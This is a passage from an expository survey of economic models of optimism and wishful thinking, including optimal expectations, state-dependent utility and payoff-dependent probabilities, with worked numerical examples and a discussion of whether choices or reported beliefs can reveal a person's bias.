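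In an invented example, a worker without protective equipment has a 0.2 chance of an illness that would lower her utility by 10. Buying the equipment lowers her utility by 1 and removes the danger. While she waits for it, fear lowers her utility by 8 times the probability she assigns to the illness. The example leaves out the risk she runs while waiting, because it is the same whatever she believes. She will buy the equipment only if she thinks the probability of illness is at least 0.1.

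| Probability she gives the illness | Cost of fear | Buys the equipment | Cost of equipment or expected illness | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the truth) | 1.6 | yes | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | yes | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 2 | 2.0 |

She does best to believe the danger is half as likely as it really is, which leaves her just worried enough to buy the protective equipment. She wouldn't buy it if her belief were below 0.1, so in that case she may as well believe the probability is 0. She would do best to believe that if she were more easily frightened. For example, if the harm from fear were 12 times the probability she believes, the totals would be 3.4 for the true probability, 2.2 for 0.1 and 2 for 0, so complete denial would give the lowest total.

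Since she foresees all this before taking the job, she will want at least 1.8 in extra wages in the first case and 2 in the second. A law requiring the equipment would cut her total cost to 1 in both cases, because she could then stop worrying without putting herself in danger. Akerlof and Dickens saw this as an argument for safety regulation that even a well-informed worker could accept.

Some evidence supports the change of attitude. *Type Indeterminacy* (Lambert Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn, 2018) cites research from 1979 in which employees changed their attitude to danger after deciding to work in a hazardous industry. There is less evidence of complete denial. In a survey of 496 workers, described in Econlib's *Job Safety*, 24 per cent of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous. The proportion was higher in the riskiest industries, which suggests that most workers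 there had not talked themselves out of the danger entirely.

Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, keeps Akerlof and Dickens's sequence, in which a person acts, forms a belief and then acts again, but adds a cost for departing from the unbiased belief, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In Yang's example, a chemical is equally likely to be safe or poisonous, and each period of work at the plant gives 2 if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous. During a slump, not working there gives −4 in either case, so the worker sensibly takes the job. When the slump ends, quitting gives 0. Another period at the plant is worth −1 under the unbiased probabilities, so at the outset the worker intends to quit at that point. But a worker whose probability of poison has fallen below 1/3 by then will stay.

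Here, the coefficient k corresponds to how strongly the worker wants to feel good about the job. If both periods count equally and k is above about 0.08, the worker stays at the plant. The worker would have been better off signing a contract to leave, even though the first decision was not a mistake and no news has arrived since.

### A belief scored by the true probabilities

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, apply the same trade-off to pleasure as well as fear. In their theory a person benefits from a belief twice, first while she looks forward to the future and again when it arrives. With two periods, a belief P scores

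W(P) = Σ P(s) × u(f_P(s)) + Σ p(s) × u(f_P(s)),

where p is the unbiased belief and f_P is the act with the highest expected utility according to P. The first sum is her anticipatory utility. The second is how well she will actually do on average, so it uses the true probabilities, which the theory identifies with the unbiased ones. Her optimal expectations are the beliefs with the highest total. (Brunnermeier and Parker use the average of the two sums, which ranks beliefs in the same order.)

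The same act appears in both sums. A person can't enjoy the thought of being rich next year while saving as much as someone who expects to be poor. If only the second sum mattered, the unbiased belief would be best, because it leads to the best act. Brunnermeier and Parker think economists who count only the second sum are inconsistent, since they assume people care enough about the future to plan for it but get no pleasure or pain from thinking about it.

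The theory's one firm limit on belief is that nobody can believe in something impossible. Someone with a lottery ticket can be sure she will win, but someone without a ticket can't. A person may, however, rule out something possible.

In the standard bet, let q be the probability she gives the good state. She accepts if q is above L ÷ (1 + L), which is one half when L is 1. Her anticipatory utility is then q − (1 − q) × L, and her actual average is 0.4 − 0.6 × L. The second figure does not contain q. Once she is optimistic enough to take the bet, further optimism does no further damage, so she may as well be certain. Certainty scores

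1 + 0.4 − 0.6 × L = 1.4 − 0.6 × L,

and refusing scores 0. She therefore deludes herself completely if L is below 7/3, and has no reason to delude herself at all if L is above it.

If the loss L is 1, being certain of winning scores 0.8. If L is 2.3, certainty still scores 0.02, so she takes a bet that loses 0.98 on average, sure that she will win. If L is 2.4, she refuses the bet. Partial optimism can lead her to take a losing bet while giving her little to look forward to. If L is 2 and she gives the good state a probability of 0.7, she takes the bet and loses 0.8 on average, but expects a gain of only 0.1.

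Every belief that leads her to refuse scores 0, and the accurate belief, 0.4, is only one of them. So the model doesn't imply that her belief is accurate when L is above 7/3.

### Choosing how much to bet

The result is all-or-nothing because the bet is. Most of Brunnermeier and Parker's analysis concerns investors who choose how much to invest, and each increase in optimism changes the amount they choose.

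The earlier investor with logarithmic utility can buy an asset that doubles her money in a good state, which has an unbiased probability of 0.6, and loses it all in a bad one. If she believes the good state has probability q, she invests a share 2q − 1 of her wealth. Her scores under several beliefs are as follows.

| Probability she gives the good state | Share invested | Anticipatory utility | Actual average utility | Score |
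|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 0.22 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.64 | −1.15 | −0.52 |

Her best belief is about 0.82. She doesn't stay at 0.6 because moving to 0.61 raises her anticipatory utility by 0.0043 and lowers her actual average by only 0.0002. The loss is so small because investing slightly more than the best amount makes very little difference. Brunnermeier and Parker call this a first-order gain against a second-order cost. They show that the unbiased belief is never the best when an asset's expected return differs from the safe one's. She stops short of certainty because she would then invest nearly everything, with a 40 per cent chance of ruin.

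The bias is moderate only compared with certainty. She invests more than three times the sensible share, so much that, given the true probabilities, she would be better off investing nothing.

Brunnermeier and Parker also find that an optimist may bet in the opposite direction from an unbiased investor. In their main example, a risky asset has a 75 per cent chance of a modest gain and a 25 per cent chance of a much larger loss, a skew they compare to that of the US stock market. The investors are identical and quite cautious. If they were all unbiased, the asset would cost 1 and nobody would hold it, since it would return no more on average than a safe bond.

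With optimal expectations, the asset's price has to fall to 0.986 before buyers and sellers balance. At that price, 78 per cent of people put the chance of a gain at 0.82 and invest 19 per cent of their wealth in the asset. The other 22 per cent put the chance at 0.38 and bet against the asset, with a position worth 67 per cent of their wealth. The true chance is 0.75, which nobody believes. The second group are pessimistic about the asset but optimistic about their own bet, which raises their wealth by about 40 per cent if the asset falls and reduces it by about 15 per cent if it rises. Both beliefs score equally well, so the theory determines how many people hold each belief but not which people.

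Like a lottery ticket, a bet against this asset has a small chance of a big win. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that people whose utility has no upper bound will buy an asset that loses money on average if its payoffs are skewed enough in this way. They mention Swedish bonds that pay large sums to a few randomly chosen holders instead of interest to everyone, and a German savings plan in which the bank keeps a fifth of each month's savings in exchange for lottery entries.

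Brunnermeier and Parker argue that more realistic investors need not drive such people out of the market. They say these optimists are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because they become less optimistic when mistakes become expensive, and that happier people tend to be healthier. But if the investor in the table made the same investment repeatedly, her wealth would shrink in the long run by about a tenth each time, while an unbiased investor's would grow by 2 per cent.

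### Who knows the true probabilities?

Some part of her mind has to take account of the true probability of 0.4 to work out that certainty of winning is the best belief about the standard bet. But if she knows that the probability is 0.4, it is hard to see how she can also be certain of winning.

Brunnermeier and Parker answer that the process is hard-wired and unconscious. The person doesn't know that her beliefs may be biased, so she can't work backwards from them to the truth. They suggest that people first approach a problem with too much optimism and then think harder about it when a mistake would do more harm. For example, someone may start by believing that a paper will be easy to write, and question this only when she has to commit to presenting it. Like Caplin and Leahy, they also mention selective memory.

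This is believable as a rough tendency, since people can be more careful about big decisions without calculating anything. But a habit of that kind is unlikely to switch from certainty to a realistic belief just when the loss passes 7/3, and even deciding that a mistake would be serious takes some idea of the odds. The exact predictions require some part of the mind to weigh the odds and losses more accurately than the person consciously does. Akerlof and Dickens's model makes an even more awkward assumption, that workers know the true risk when they take the job and foresee that they will later deny it.

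Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues avoid the puzzle differently. They use the mathematics of quantum mechanics to describe people whose preferences are unsettled until they choose. The choice itself fixes the attitude, so the person has no earlier attitude to hide from herself. This approach suits questions such as whether a dull task was enjoyable better than it suits the solvent example, because the worker may have had good evidence about the solvent before she applied for the job.

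### Paying people to be accurate

If only the bad choices it leads to limit optimism, people who have no choice to make should be as optimistic as possible. Chen (2013), in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*, makes this point about people who have no control over an outcome. Someone who inherited the standard bet and couldn't get rid of it should be certain of the good state, and every football fan whose team has any chance of winning should be certain that it will win.

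At the other extreme, a large enough penalty for mistakes should remove nearly all the bias. Recall the shareholder whose unbiased forecast of a price is £100 and whose utility rises by 0.05 for each pound on it. Suppose she must also announce a forecast, and loses c times the square of her error. Every extra pound of optimism adds 0.05 to her anticipatory utility. It doesn't make her dread the penalty more, since she believes her own forecast, but it does increase the penalty she will actually pay. If her forecast is already b pounds too high, raising it slightly increases the average penalty at a rate of 2 × c × b. The two effects balance when

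b = 0.05 ÷ (2 × c).

When the penalty c is 0.005, she forecasts £105. She forecasts £100.50 if the penalty is ten times as large, and £150 if it is a tenth as large. In Mayraz's model, she forecasts £105 whatever the penalty. Chen takes Mayraz's experiment on price forecasts as evidence against Brunnermeier and Parker's model.

Brunnermeier and Parker reply by citing evidence that people report optimistic probabilities mainly when nothing depends on them, and that weather forecasters and people who set gambling odds are very accurate. They doubt that practice alone explains this accuracy. They also accept that something other than bad choices may keep beliefs near the truth, and say that the model could include a penalty for large distortions. It would then have both the limit from bad choices and the one in Caplin and Leahy's model. This seems sensible, but it gives up the idea that the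 choices alone determine how biased a person is.

In this model, the amount of bias depends on the harm from a mistake relative to the pleasure the belief gives, so bigger bets do not always reduce bias. For example, doubling both the gain and the loss of the standard bet doubles every score and leaves the best belief unchanged.

### An option nobody takes

Spiegler (2008), in *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics*, objects that in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, an option that a person doesn't choose can change her choice. As Chen reports it, his example has three lotteries. The first pays nothing. The second pays 1 in one state and loses k in all the others. The third pays more than 1 in that same state but loses n in the others. When only the first two are available, she may become certain of the winning state and take the second. If the third is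 added, the same certainty would lead her to take it instead. When n is large, taking the third would be so costly that she gives up her optimism and takes the first.

When the standard bet with a loss of 2 is the only one on offer, certainty of the good state scores 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, so she accepts it. If she is also offered a wilder bet on the same event, which gains 2 or loses 10, certainty would lead her to take that one instead, for a score of 2 + 0.8 − 6 = −3.2. To keep preferring the standard bet, she must give the good state a probability of no more than 8/9. At 8/9 she looks forward to a gain of only 0.67 from the standard bet and loses 0.8 on average, for a score of −0.13. Refusing both bets scores 0, so she refuses both, including the standard bet she would have accepted on its own.

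The reversal depends on the numbers. If the wilder bet lost 20, she could let her probability rise to about 0.95 without being tempted to take that bet, and the standard bet would again score just above 0.

An unbiased person with a fixed belief never behaves like this, and most theories of rational choice forbid it. Caplin and Leahy's optimist doesn't do it either, because the value she gives each option doesn't depend on what else is on offer. But the behavior makes some psychological sense. Someone who enjoys a friendly card game might stay at home if there were a high-stakes table in the next room, because she knows she might join it once she started to feel lucky. Brunnermeier and Parker list the influence of unchosen options among the things their approach can explain. But in their theory she doesn't know that her beliefs are biased, so her avoidance of the danger would have to come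 from the unconscious process.

Spiegler's other criticism rests on his proof that the person in this model never prefers to avoid information, even though the pleasure of hoping seems an obvious reason to avoid it. In the standard bet, if she is already certain of the good state, then by Bayes' rule a discouraging report that doesn't rule out that state leaves her certain, so she can hear it and keep hoping. Caplin and Leahy's model can explain why some people refuse a medical test because they would rather keep hoping, but this model has trouble doing so.

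### When pessimism is the better belief

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, high hopes harm a person only through the choices they lead her to make. Chen adds disappointment by having the person compare the result with what she expected. A shortfall hurts her more than an equally large pleasant surprise pleases her, which psychologists call loss aversion. Higher expectations still make the wait more pleasant, but they also make a bad result more painful and a good one less enjoyable.

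A calculation shows how pessimism can be better than optimism. Suppose a woman cannot get out of the standard bet, with L = 1, and must wait so long for the result that a unit of anticipation counts as much as 1.5 units of anything that happens later. Suppose also that a shortfall hurts her twice as much as an equal surprise pleases her.

| Probability she gives the good state | Anticipation | Actual average payoff | Average surprise and disappointment | Total |
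|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.48 | −0.98 |
| 0 | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.9 |

She does best to be sure that she will lose. With these weights, pessimism is best whenever the true probability of the good state is below one half, and optimism is best above it. Chen's model has a similar cut-off, which depends on how strongly a person dislikes losses and how much they discount the future. If they don't discount the future at all, pessimism is always better.

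Chen connects the cut-off with experiments in which people were too pessimistic about difficult tasks and too optimistic about easy ones. The model may also explain why people lower their hopes as a result approaches, since they have less time left to enjoy them. Chen cites a study of students who predicted their exam marks a month before the exam and several more times between taking it and getting the result. They were too optimistic at first and too pessimistic by the end. They must have learned something from sitting the exam, but that doesn't explain why their forecasts kept falling afterwards.

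Pessimistic investors who don't realise they are biased trade cautiously, because they expect the asset to do badly. Those who do realise it may take more risk than optimists, because they have already lowered their expectations and a loss will disappoint them less.

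## Whether choices can reveal optimism

The examples so far have specified the person's utilities and probabilities. An outsider who wants to know whether a real person is an optimist has to infer both from what she says or does. Economists mostly use her choices, because she can lose money on a bet but usually not by misdescribing her beliefs. Savage's theorem shows that exactly one set of probabilities fits the choices of anyone who obeys his postulates, but the set is unique only because the theorem assumes that she uses the same probabilities for every act.

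### A man with no luck

Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen (2016), in *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility*, imagine a man gambling on whether more rain will fall tomorrow in northern or in southern Ghana. When he will get $100 either way, he gives the north a probability of 0.5. He lowers this to 0.4 when the prize for the north rises to $1,000, and to 0.2 when it rises to $10,000. He says that random outcomes tend to go badly for him. To choose between two gambles, he calculates the expected utility of each using the probabilities he assigns under that gamble, and takes the one with the higher expected utility.

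Such a person's choices need not be odd. Dillenberger and colleagues prove that anyone who obeys Savage's postulates can equally well be described as a pessimist of this kind, or as an optimist, with a different utility function.

The proof for two states takes only a few lines. Let an act give utility u₁ in the first state and u₂ in the second, and let p be the probability that Savage's method assigns to the first. The act's value is U = p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂. Now apply some increasing function φ to the value of every act. The order of the acts stays the same, so φ(U) describes the same choices. Can φ(U) also be somebody's expected utility? An act that gives u in both states now has the value φ(u), so φ(u) has to be her utility for that outcome. Her probability P for the first state must then satisfy

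φ(U) = P × φ(u₁) + (1 − P) × φ(u₂),

which gives

P = [φ(U) − φ(u₂)] ÷ [φ(u₁) − φ(u₂)].

Because U lies between u₁ and u₂, P lies between 0 and 1. As the two payoffs approach each other, P approaches p.

She is an optimist if φ flattens out as utility rises, as a square root does. In that case, φ of an average is higher than the average of the φ values, so the better state needs extra probability to make up the difference. If φ gets steeper instead, as a square does, the better state needs less probability, and she is a pessimist.

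### The standard bet again

Adding 2 to every utility in the standard bet keeps the square roots simple and changes none of an unbiased person's choices. The bet now gives 3 or 1, and refusing it gives 2 for certain. The unbiased person values the bet at 1.8 and refuses.

The optimist's utilities are the square roots of these numbers: 1.73 for winning, 1.41 for refusing and 1 for losing. Her probability for the good state is (√1.8 − 1) ÷ (√3 − 1) = 0.467. The bet's expected utility is therefore 1.34, which is less than 1.41, so she refuses it too. If the good payoff rises from 3 to 8, her probability rises to 0.519, and she and the unbiased person both accept. The table adds a pessimist, whose utilities are the squares of the same numbers, and the gentler bet that loses only 0.5.

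| Payoffs | Unbiased person's probability for the good state | Optimist's | Pessimist's | What all three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.28 | refuse |
| 3 or 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.442 | 0.32 | accept |
| 8 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.519 | 0.21 | accept |

The optimist makes the same choices as the unbiased person because her greater confidence in gains, which makes her bolder, is offset by the caution that comes from caring less about each further gain.

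Act-dependent beliefs can violate Savage's theory, as they did when an optimist preferred the standard bet to the gentler one, but they don't have to. This optimist is also more hopeful about the harsher bet, but she still values the gentler one more, at 1.45 against 1.34. The formula links her probabilities to her utilities closely enough to prevent the earlier optimist's mistake. Dillenberger and colleagues contrast this with a 1984 theory by the economist John Hey, in which probabilities also depend on the payoffs but without such a link, so optimists can break the rules of expected utility.

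With three or more states, her choices don't even determine what her probabilities are if she is an optimist. Suppose three equally likely states give 9, 4 and 1, so that the optimist's utilities are 3, 2 and 1. The average of these utilities, weighted by her probabilities, has to be √(14/3), or about 2.16. Probabilities of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.25 give this average, but so do 0.49, 0.17 and 0.33. Dillenberger and colleagues suggest using the set closest to the unbiased probabilities, which is the first set here, but they offer this only as one simple way to choose among the many sets that fit.

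A real person's hopes are very unlikely to match her utilities this exactly, which is a reason to doubt that many such optimists exist. But this doesn't help an observer who has only her choices, because those choices fit both descriptions equally well.

The difference can matter to someone giving advice. Suppose a doctor works out a patient's utilities from her choices, assuming that her probabilities are fixed, and gets 3, 2 and 1 for a good, a middling and a bad result. Clinical trials show that a treatment has a 53 per cent chance of the good result and otherwise leads to the bad one. The alternative is certain to give the middling result. The doctor calculates the treatment's expected utility as 0.53 × 3 + 0.47 × 1 = 2.06, which is more than 2, and recommends it. But if the patient is the optimist, the doctor has mistaken her optimism for a tolerance of risk, and the treatment is worth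 1.39 to her while the alternative is worth 1.41.

### Three women who take the bet

Caplin and Leahy's decision maker poses the same problem. The logarithm and the division by k in her value for an act don't change how she ranks her options, so she chooses exactly like an unbiased, risk-loving person whose utility is e^(k × u).

A third possibility is to take φ as the logarithm in Dillenberger and colleagues' formula, which produces a less extreme optimist who incurs no utility penalty for her beliefs. With a coefficient of 1 and the original payoffs, the three compare as follows.

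| | Probability for the good state when she considers the bet | Utility of winning, refusing and losing | Cost of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, enjoys risk | 0.4 | 2.72, 1, 0.37 | none |
| Optimist with free beliefs | 0.63 | 1, 0, −1 | none |
| Caplin and Leahy's optimist | 0.83 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.39 |

All three take the standard bet, and they would also choose alike on every other bet on these states. So even if an observer could rule out a taste for risk, she couldn't infer the size of the bias from their choices.

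The cautious version of the formula, which Hansen and Sargent use for people who fear that their model is wrong, has the same ambiguity. Dillenberger and colleagues cite Tomasz Strzalecki's finding that an observer cannot tell this fear from an ordinary dislike of risk by looking at people's choices. He warned that a government's best policy could then depend on which description an economist happened to prefer.

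### When the state changes what money is worth

The economist Robert Aumann raised a different difficulty in a letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. The philosopher Jean Baccelli develops several versions of Aumann's example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015).

A surgeon's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the chances are even. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so an extra pound will be worth half as much to him. A prize of £100 if she lives is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same prize if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, so he bets as if she were twice as likely to live as to die. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and Savage's method assigns her survival a probability of 2/3. Anyone who knew the medical odds and judged him by his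 bets would take him for a wishful thinker, though his belief is accurate.

Baccelli gives a more extreme case, in which a political expert believes a certain candidate will win but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She therefore has no interest in betting on him, and her bets suggest that she is certain he will lose.

The general argument is simple arithmetic. For any other probabilities q that rule out no state,

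p(s) × u = q(s) × [p(s) ÷ q(s)] × u,

so one can replace her probabilities with q as long as one also rescales how much things matter to her in each state. The unbiased person values the standard bet at −0.2. Someone who gives the good state 0.6, but to whom payoffs matter two-thirds as much in the good state and one and a half times as much in the bad one, gets 0.6 × 2/3 − 0.4 × 3/2 = −0.2 as well.

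Savage's postulates exclude some such cases. Suppose that the surgeon will become more cautious about money if his wife dies, so that £x will be worth only √x to him rather than x. He gives her death a probability of 0.5 and a particular sort of recovery a probability of 0.1. For a prize of £100 he prefers to bet on the recovery, which is worth 10 to him against 5 for a bet on her death. For a prize of £9 he prefers to bet on her death, which is worth 1.5 against 0.9. The size of the prize has changed which event he bets on, which Savage's fourth postulate forbids, so an observer would at least know that something was wrong. The observer would see no such violation if her death instead made the surgeon enjoy everything exactly half as much.

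Aumann's argument replaces one fixed set of probabilities with another, whereas Dillenberger and colleagues' probabilities change with the payoffs. Dillenberger and colleagues point out that Aumann's method cannot produce such probabilities, so an observer has to deal with both state-dependent utility and payoff-dependent probabilities. The problem of state-dependent utility also arises with market data. Echenique and Saito (2015) show that, under certain assumptions about the data, purchases fit Savage's theory exactly when they fit a theory with state-dependent utility.

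### An archer who might miss on purpose

Savage also assumes that the person cannot influence the state. Economists call the opposite case moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a generous policy may make its owner careless. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, describes an Olympic archer who is indifferent between staking $100 on winning, on losing and on a coin toss. With $100,000 at stake, the archer might much prefer to bet on losing, because he could then aim to miss.

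Drèze proves that, under plausible axioms, such a person acts as if he had a set of probabilities to choose from, one for each thing he might do. He values a bet by the most favourable member of the set:

V(f) = the largest value of Σ π(s) × u(f(s)), for all π in the set.

Suppose a woman can set the probability of the good state anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. If she takes the standard bet, she will set it to 0.6, so the bet is worth 0.2 to her. If she takes the reversed bet, which wins in the bad state, she will set it to 0.3, so that bet is worth 0.4. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, adds that she only has to believe she has this influence to value the bets this way. A gambler who believes that blowing on the dice helps will bet the same way. So will someone who doesn't believe she has any influence but takes the most hopeful view of any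 bet she considers.

Drèze tests for moral hazard by asking whether a person cares when a coin is tossed. In the archer's case, the coin decides whether he gets the $100,000 for winning the contest or for losing it. If he wants the toss before the contest rather than after, he presumably plans to try to win or lose depending on the result.

This wouldn't distinguish the archer from an optimist, who also prefers the early toss even though she can do nothing with the information. If a coin decides between the standard bet and the reversed one in advance, an optimist with the same range of probabilities can be hopeful about whichever bet she gets, for an average value of 0.3. If the coin is tossed afterwards, she has an even chance of winning or losing in both states, so the bet is worth 0 and she has nothing to be hopeful about. To tell the two apart, the observer has to remove the archer's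 influence on the outcome, for example by using an event that has already happened.

### Beliefs that show in choices

Replacing "largest" with "smallest" in Drèze's formula gives the best-known theory of caution about unknown odds, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. Their decision maker considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. The usual interpretation is that she doesn't know enough to settle on one distribution.

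Rank-dependent theories produce changing weights in another way. They order the states from best to worst under the act in question, and give each state a weight that depends on its place in the order as well as on its probability. If w is an increasing function that runs from 0 to 1, then

weight of a state = w(probability of doing at least this well) − w(probability of doing better).

An optimist's w rises steeply at first, as a square root does, so the best states get extra weight. For the standard bet and its reverse, the rules give the following results.

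| Rule | Weight on the good state in the standard bet | Value | Weight on the good state in the reversed bet | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Best of the range 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Worst of the range 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.40 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| Rank-dependent, with a square root | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli observes that most alternatives to expected utility have this form, with one utility function and probabilities that vary with the act. But unlike Dillenberger and colleagues' optimist, people who follow these rules can break Savage's postulates in ways an observer can see.

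They usually break the postulate called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence should not affect which of them a person prefers. Suppose four evenly matched horses, A, B, C and D, are in a race, and an optimist ignores the worse half of what could happen, as one of Burgh and Melo's decision makers does. In effect, she uses the most favourable probabilities that no more than double any horse's chance of winning. One bet gives her 10 if A wins, and the other gives her 7 if either A or B wins. Both give the same amount if C wins and nothing if D wins.

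| What both bets give if C wins | Value of the bet on A | Value of the bet on A or B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.5 |

She switches from one bet to the other because of a payoff the two bets share. When C pays nothing, two of her best outcomes come from A and B, so she wants a prize on each. When C pays 12, she needs only one more good outcome and wants it to be as big as possible. A rank-dependent optimist with weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 switches in the same way. An unbiased person never switches this way, whatever her attitude to risk, and neither does Caplin and Leahy's optimist.

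Pessimists also switch bets when the payoff for D changes. Suppose the bet on A or B pays 4 instead of 7, and both bets pay 12 if C wins. Someone who averages only the worse half of each bet's outcomes prefers the bet on A or B if both bets pay nothing when D wins, but prefers the bet on A if both pay 12 when D wins.

Whether choices can reveal optimism therefore depends on its exact form. Strzalecki's 2011 paper *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* considers cautious people who weigh expected utility against a penalty for departing from a reference belief. It proves that the people who obey the sure-thing principle are exactly those whose penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Reversing the signs gives the same result for optimists. Caplin and Leahy use this penalty, which makes the mathematics easy but also makes optimism hardest to detect from choices.

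Probabilities that change with the bet can even help an observer with Aumann's problem. Other probabilities can explain the surgeon's choices if we rescale how much money matters to him in each state, but the same rescaling has to work for every bet. Suppose a woman's probability for the good state is 0.6 with one bet and 0.3 with another. Baccelli proves that no rescaling can then replace both with other probabilities. In general, the proof requires as many sufficiently different sets of probabilities as there are states, and it assumes that how much a state matters to her doesn't depend on the bet.

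He interprets this cautiously, because the weights in these theories may combine what a person believes with how she feels about not knowing the odds. Someone who judges the standard bet at 0.3 may expect to lose, or she may have no idea of the odds and want to be safe.

### Lotteries with known odds

Dillenberger and colleagues' remedy is to observe how the same person chooses among lotteries whose odds she knows. Savage's theory does not include such lotteries. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that a fair coin toss is just another uncertain event in his system, and its odds have to come from outside the theory.

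Choices with known odds should show her utilities without the optimism, because known odds leave less room for hope. Suppose the square-root optimist is equally happy to bet on or against an event, so that Savage's method gives it a probability of one half. She values a bet on it that gives 3 or 1 exactly as much as a certain 2. But if a fair coin decides between 3 and 1, the bet's expected utility is (1.73 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.37, and she prefers the certain 2, which has a utility of 1.41. She would need a known chance of about 57 per cent of getting the 3 to be willing to bet. The obvious explanation is that she gives a probability of 0.57 to whichever side of the uncertain event she bets on.

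The same comparison separates the unbiased woman who enjoys risk from the two optimists, although all three took the standard bet. When the chance of winning is known to be 40 per cent, she still takes the bet and they refuse it. Because both optimists refuse, the comparison doesn't separate them from each other.

Daniel Ellsberg described the most famous comparison of this kind in 1961. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A second contains 50 of each. A person wins a prize if she correctly names the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Ellsberg predicted that most people would not care which colour they bet on but would prefer the urn with the known mixture. No single probability for red in the unknown urn can explain this. If the probability of red were below one half, the probability of black would be above one half, and a bet on black would be better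 than any bet on the known urn.

In Dillenberger and colleagues' account, people who prefer to bet on the known urn are pessimists. Such a person might give red in the unknown urn a probability of 0.45 when she bets on red, and give black 0.45 when she bets on black. An optimist would prefer the unknown urn. Both may choose as Savage's ideal decision maker would as long as they bet only on the unknown urn. Their pessimism or optimism shows only when they compare it with the known one.

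One of this interpretation's two assumptions is that a prize is worth the same to her whichever urn it comes from. Other economists explain Ellsberg's prediction without this assumption, by keeping the probabilities at one half and letting her utility for the prize depend on the source. Her choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. Dillenberger and colleagues prefer theirs because the prizes are the same and only the odds differ, which is a reasonable argument but doesn't test either explanation.

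The other assumption is that her beliefs match the odds when she knows them. Gumen, Ok and Savochkin (2014), in *Decision-Making under Subjective Risk*, doubt this. People say that they feel lucky today, or that they are never lucky with slot machines, even when they know the odds. If someone is equally hopeful about coins and horses, comparing her choices between them will make her look unbiased. If Mayraz and Caplin and Leahy are right that a fair coin leaves little room for wishful thinking, the comparison works well for the optimism they describe.

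### Changed stakes

An observer can also get the kind of information that Kovach's axiom uses by changing what a person has at stake before she chooses. But a stake can change choices without changing beliefs. The elder of Mayraz's sisters turned down a bet that would have cancelled her inheritance, because she had become too hopeful to give it up. An unbiased woman with the utility e^u would also turn it down, because she enjoys risk. Keeping the inheritance is worth 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 1.31 to her, and giving it up is worth 1. A woman who dislikes risk may accept the bet even though her stake has made her more hopeful. The observer therefore needs to know how a person feels about risk when her beliefs cannot change.

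One way to distinguish optimism from a taste for risk is to give a third sister the same bet with known odds of 40 per cent. If she also refuses to cancel it, the elder sister's refusal isn't evidence of optimism. If she gladly cancels it, a taste for risk is a poor explanation for the elder sister's refusal. This test assumes that the sisters have similar tastes, or that the observer has enough people in each group for their differences to average out. It also assumes that nobody can influence the event and that money matters equally in both states. Otherwise, the archer's and the surgeon's problems arise again.

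### Asking her

The most direct method is to ask her what she believes. Three women in the earlier table would report probabilities of 0.4, 0.63 and 0.83, so their answers would tell them apart even though their bets never could. Caplin and Leahy therefore recommend combining reported beliefs with choices.

The question has to come at the right time, because an optimist whose beliefs depend on the bet she is considering may honestly answer 0.4 before she sees the bet and 0.83 while she thinks about it. The observer must also assume that the belief she reports is the one she acts on. Gamblers may exaggerate their horse's chances for fun, and a nervous patient may repeat the doctor's figure without believing it.

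Economists often pay for accuracy to discourage careless or insincere answers, but such a payment is itself a bet. Suppose someone offers the surgeon £100 for a perfect forecast of his wife's survival, less a penalty that grows with the square of his error. If he reports a probability q, he gets 100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if she lives and 100 × (1 − q²) if she dies. He thinks the chances are even, but money will be worth half as much to him if she dies, so he does best when 1 − q = q ÷ 2. He therefore reports 2/3, the same wrong answer we would infer from his bets, although he would tell a friend one half if no money were at stake.

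Drèze and Rustichini discuss another kind of question, about hypothetical choices. One could ask the surgeon to suppose that a fair coin would decide whether his wife lived, and then ask how large a prize paid if she died would be as good as £100 paid if she lived. If he says £200, he has revealed that money would matter half as much to him without her, and the observer can correct the 2/3 to 1/2. The correction works only if he can imagine how he would feel and can set aside what he really expects when he answers. A wishful thinker may find the second especially hard.

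## Experiments on whether beliefs follow the stakes

Stakes can change people's beliefs for reasons other than wishful thinking, even when an experimenter assigns them at random. In a study from the 1990s by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others, some participants played the plaintiff in a legal case and others the defendant. Mayraz notes that the plaintiffs expected the judge to award significantly more than the defendants did, although everyone had a reason to predict accurately. Wishful thinking would explain this, but the two sides were also preparing to bargain, and each may have remembered the arguments it planned to use.

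### Farmers and bakers

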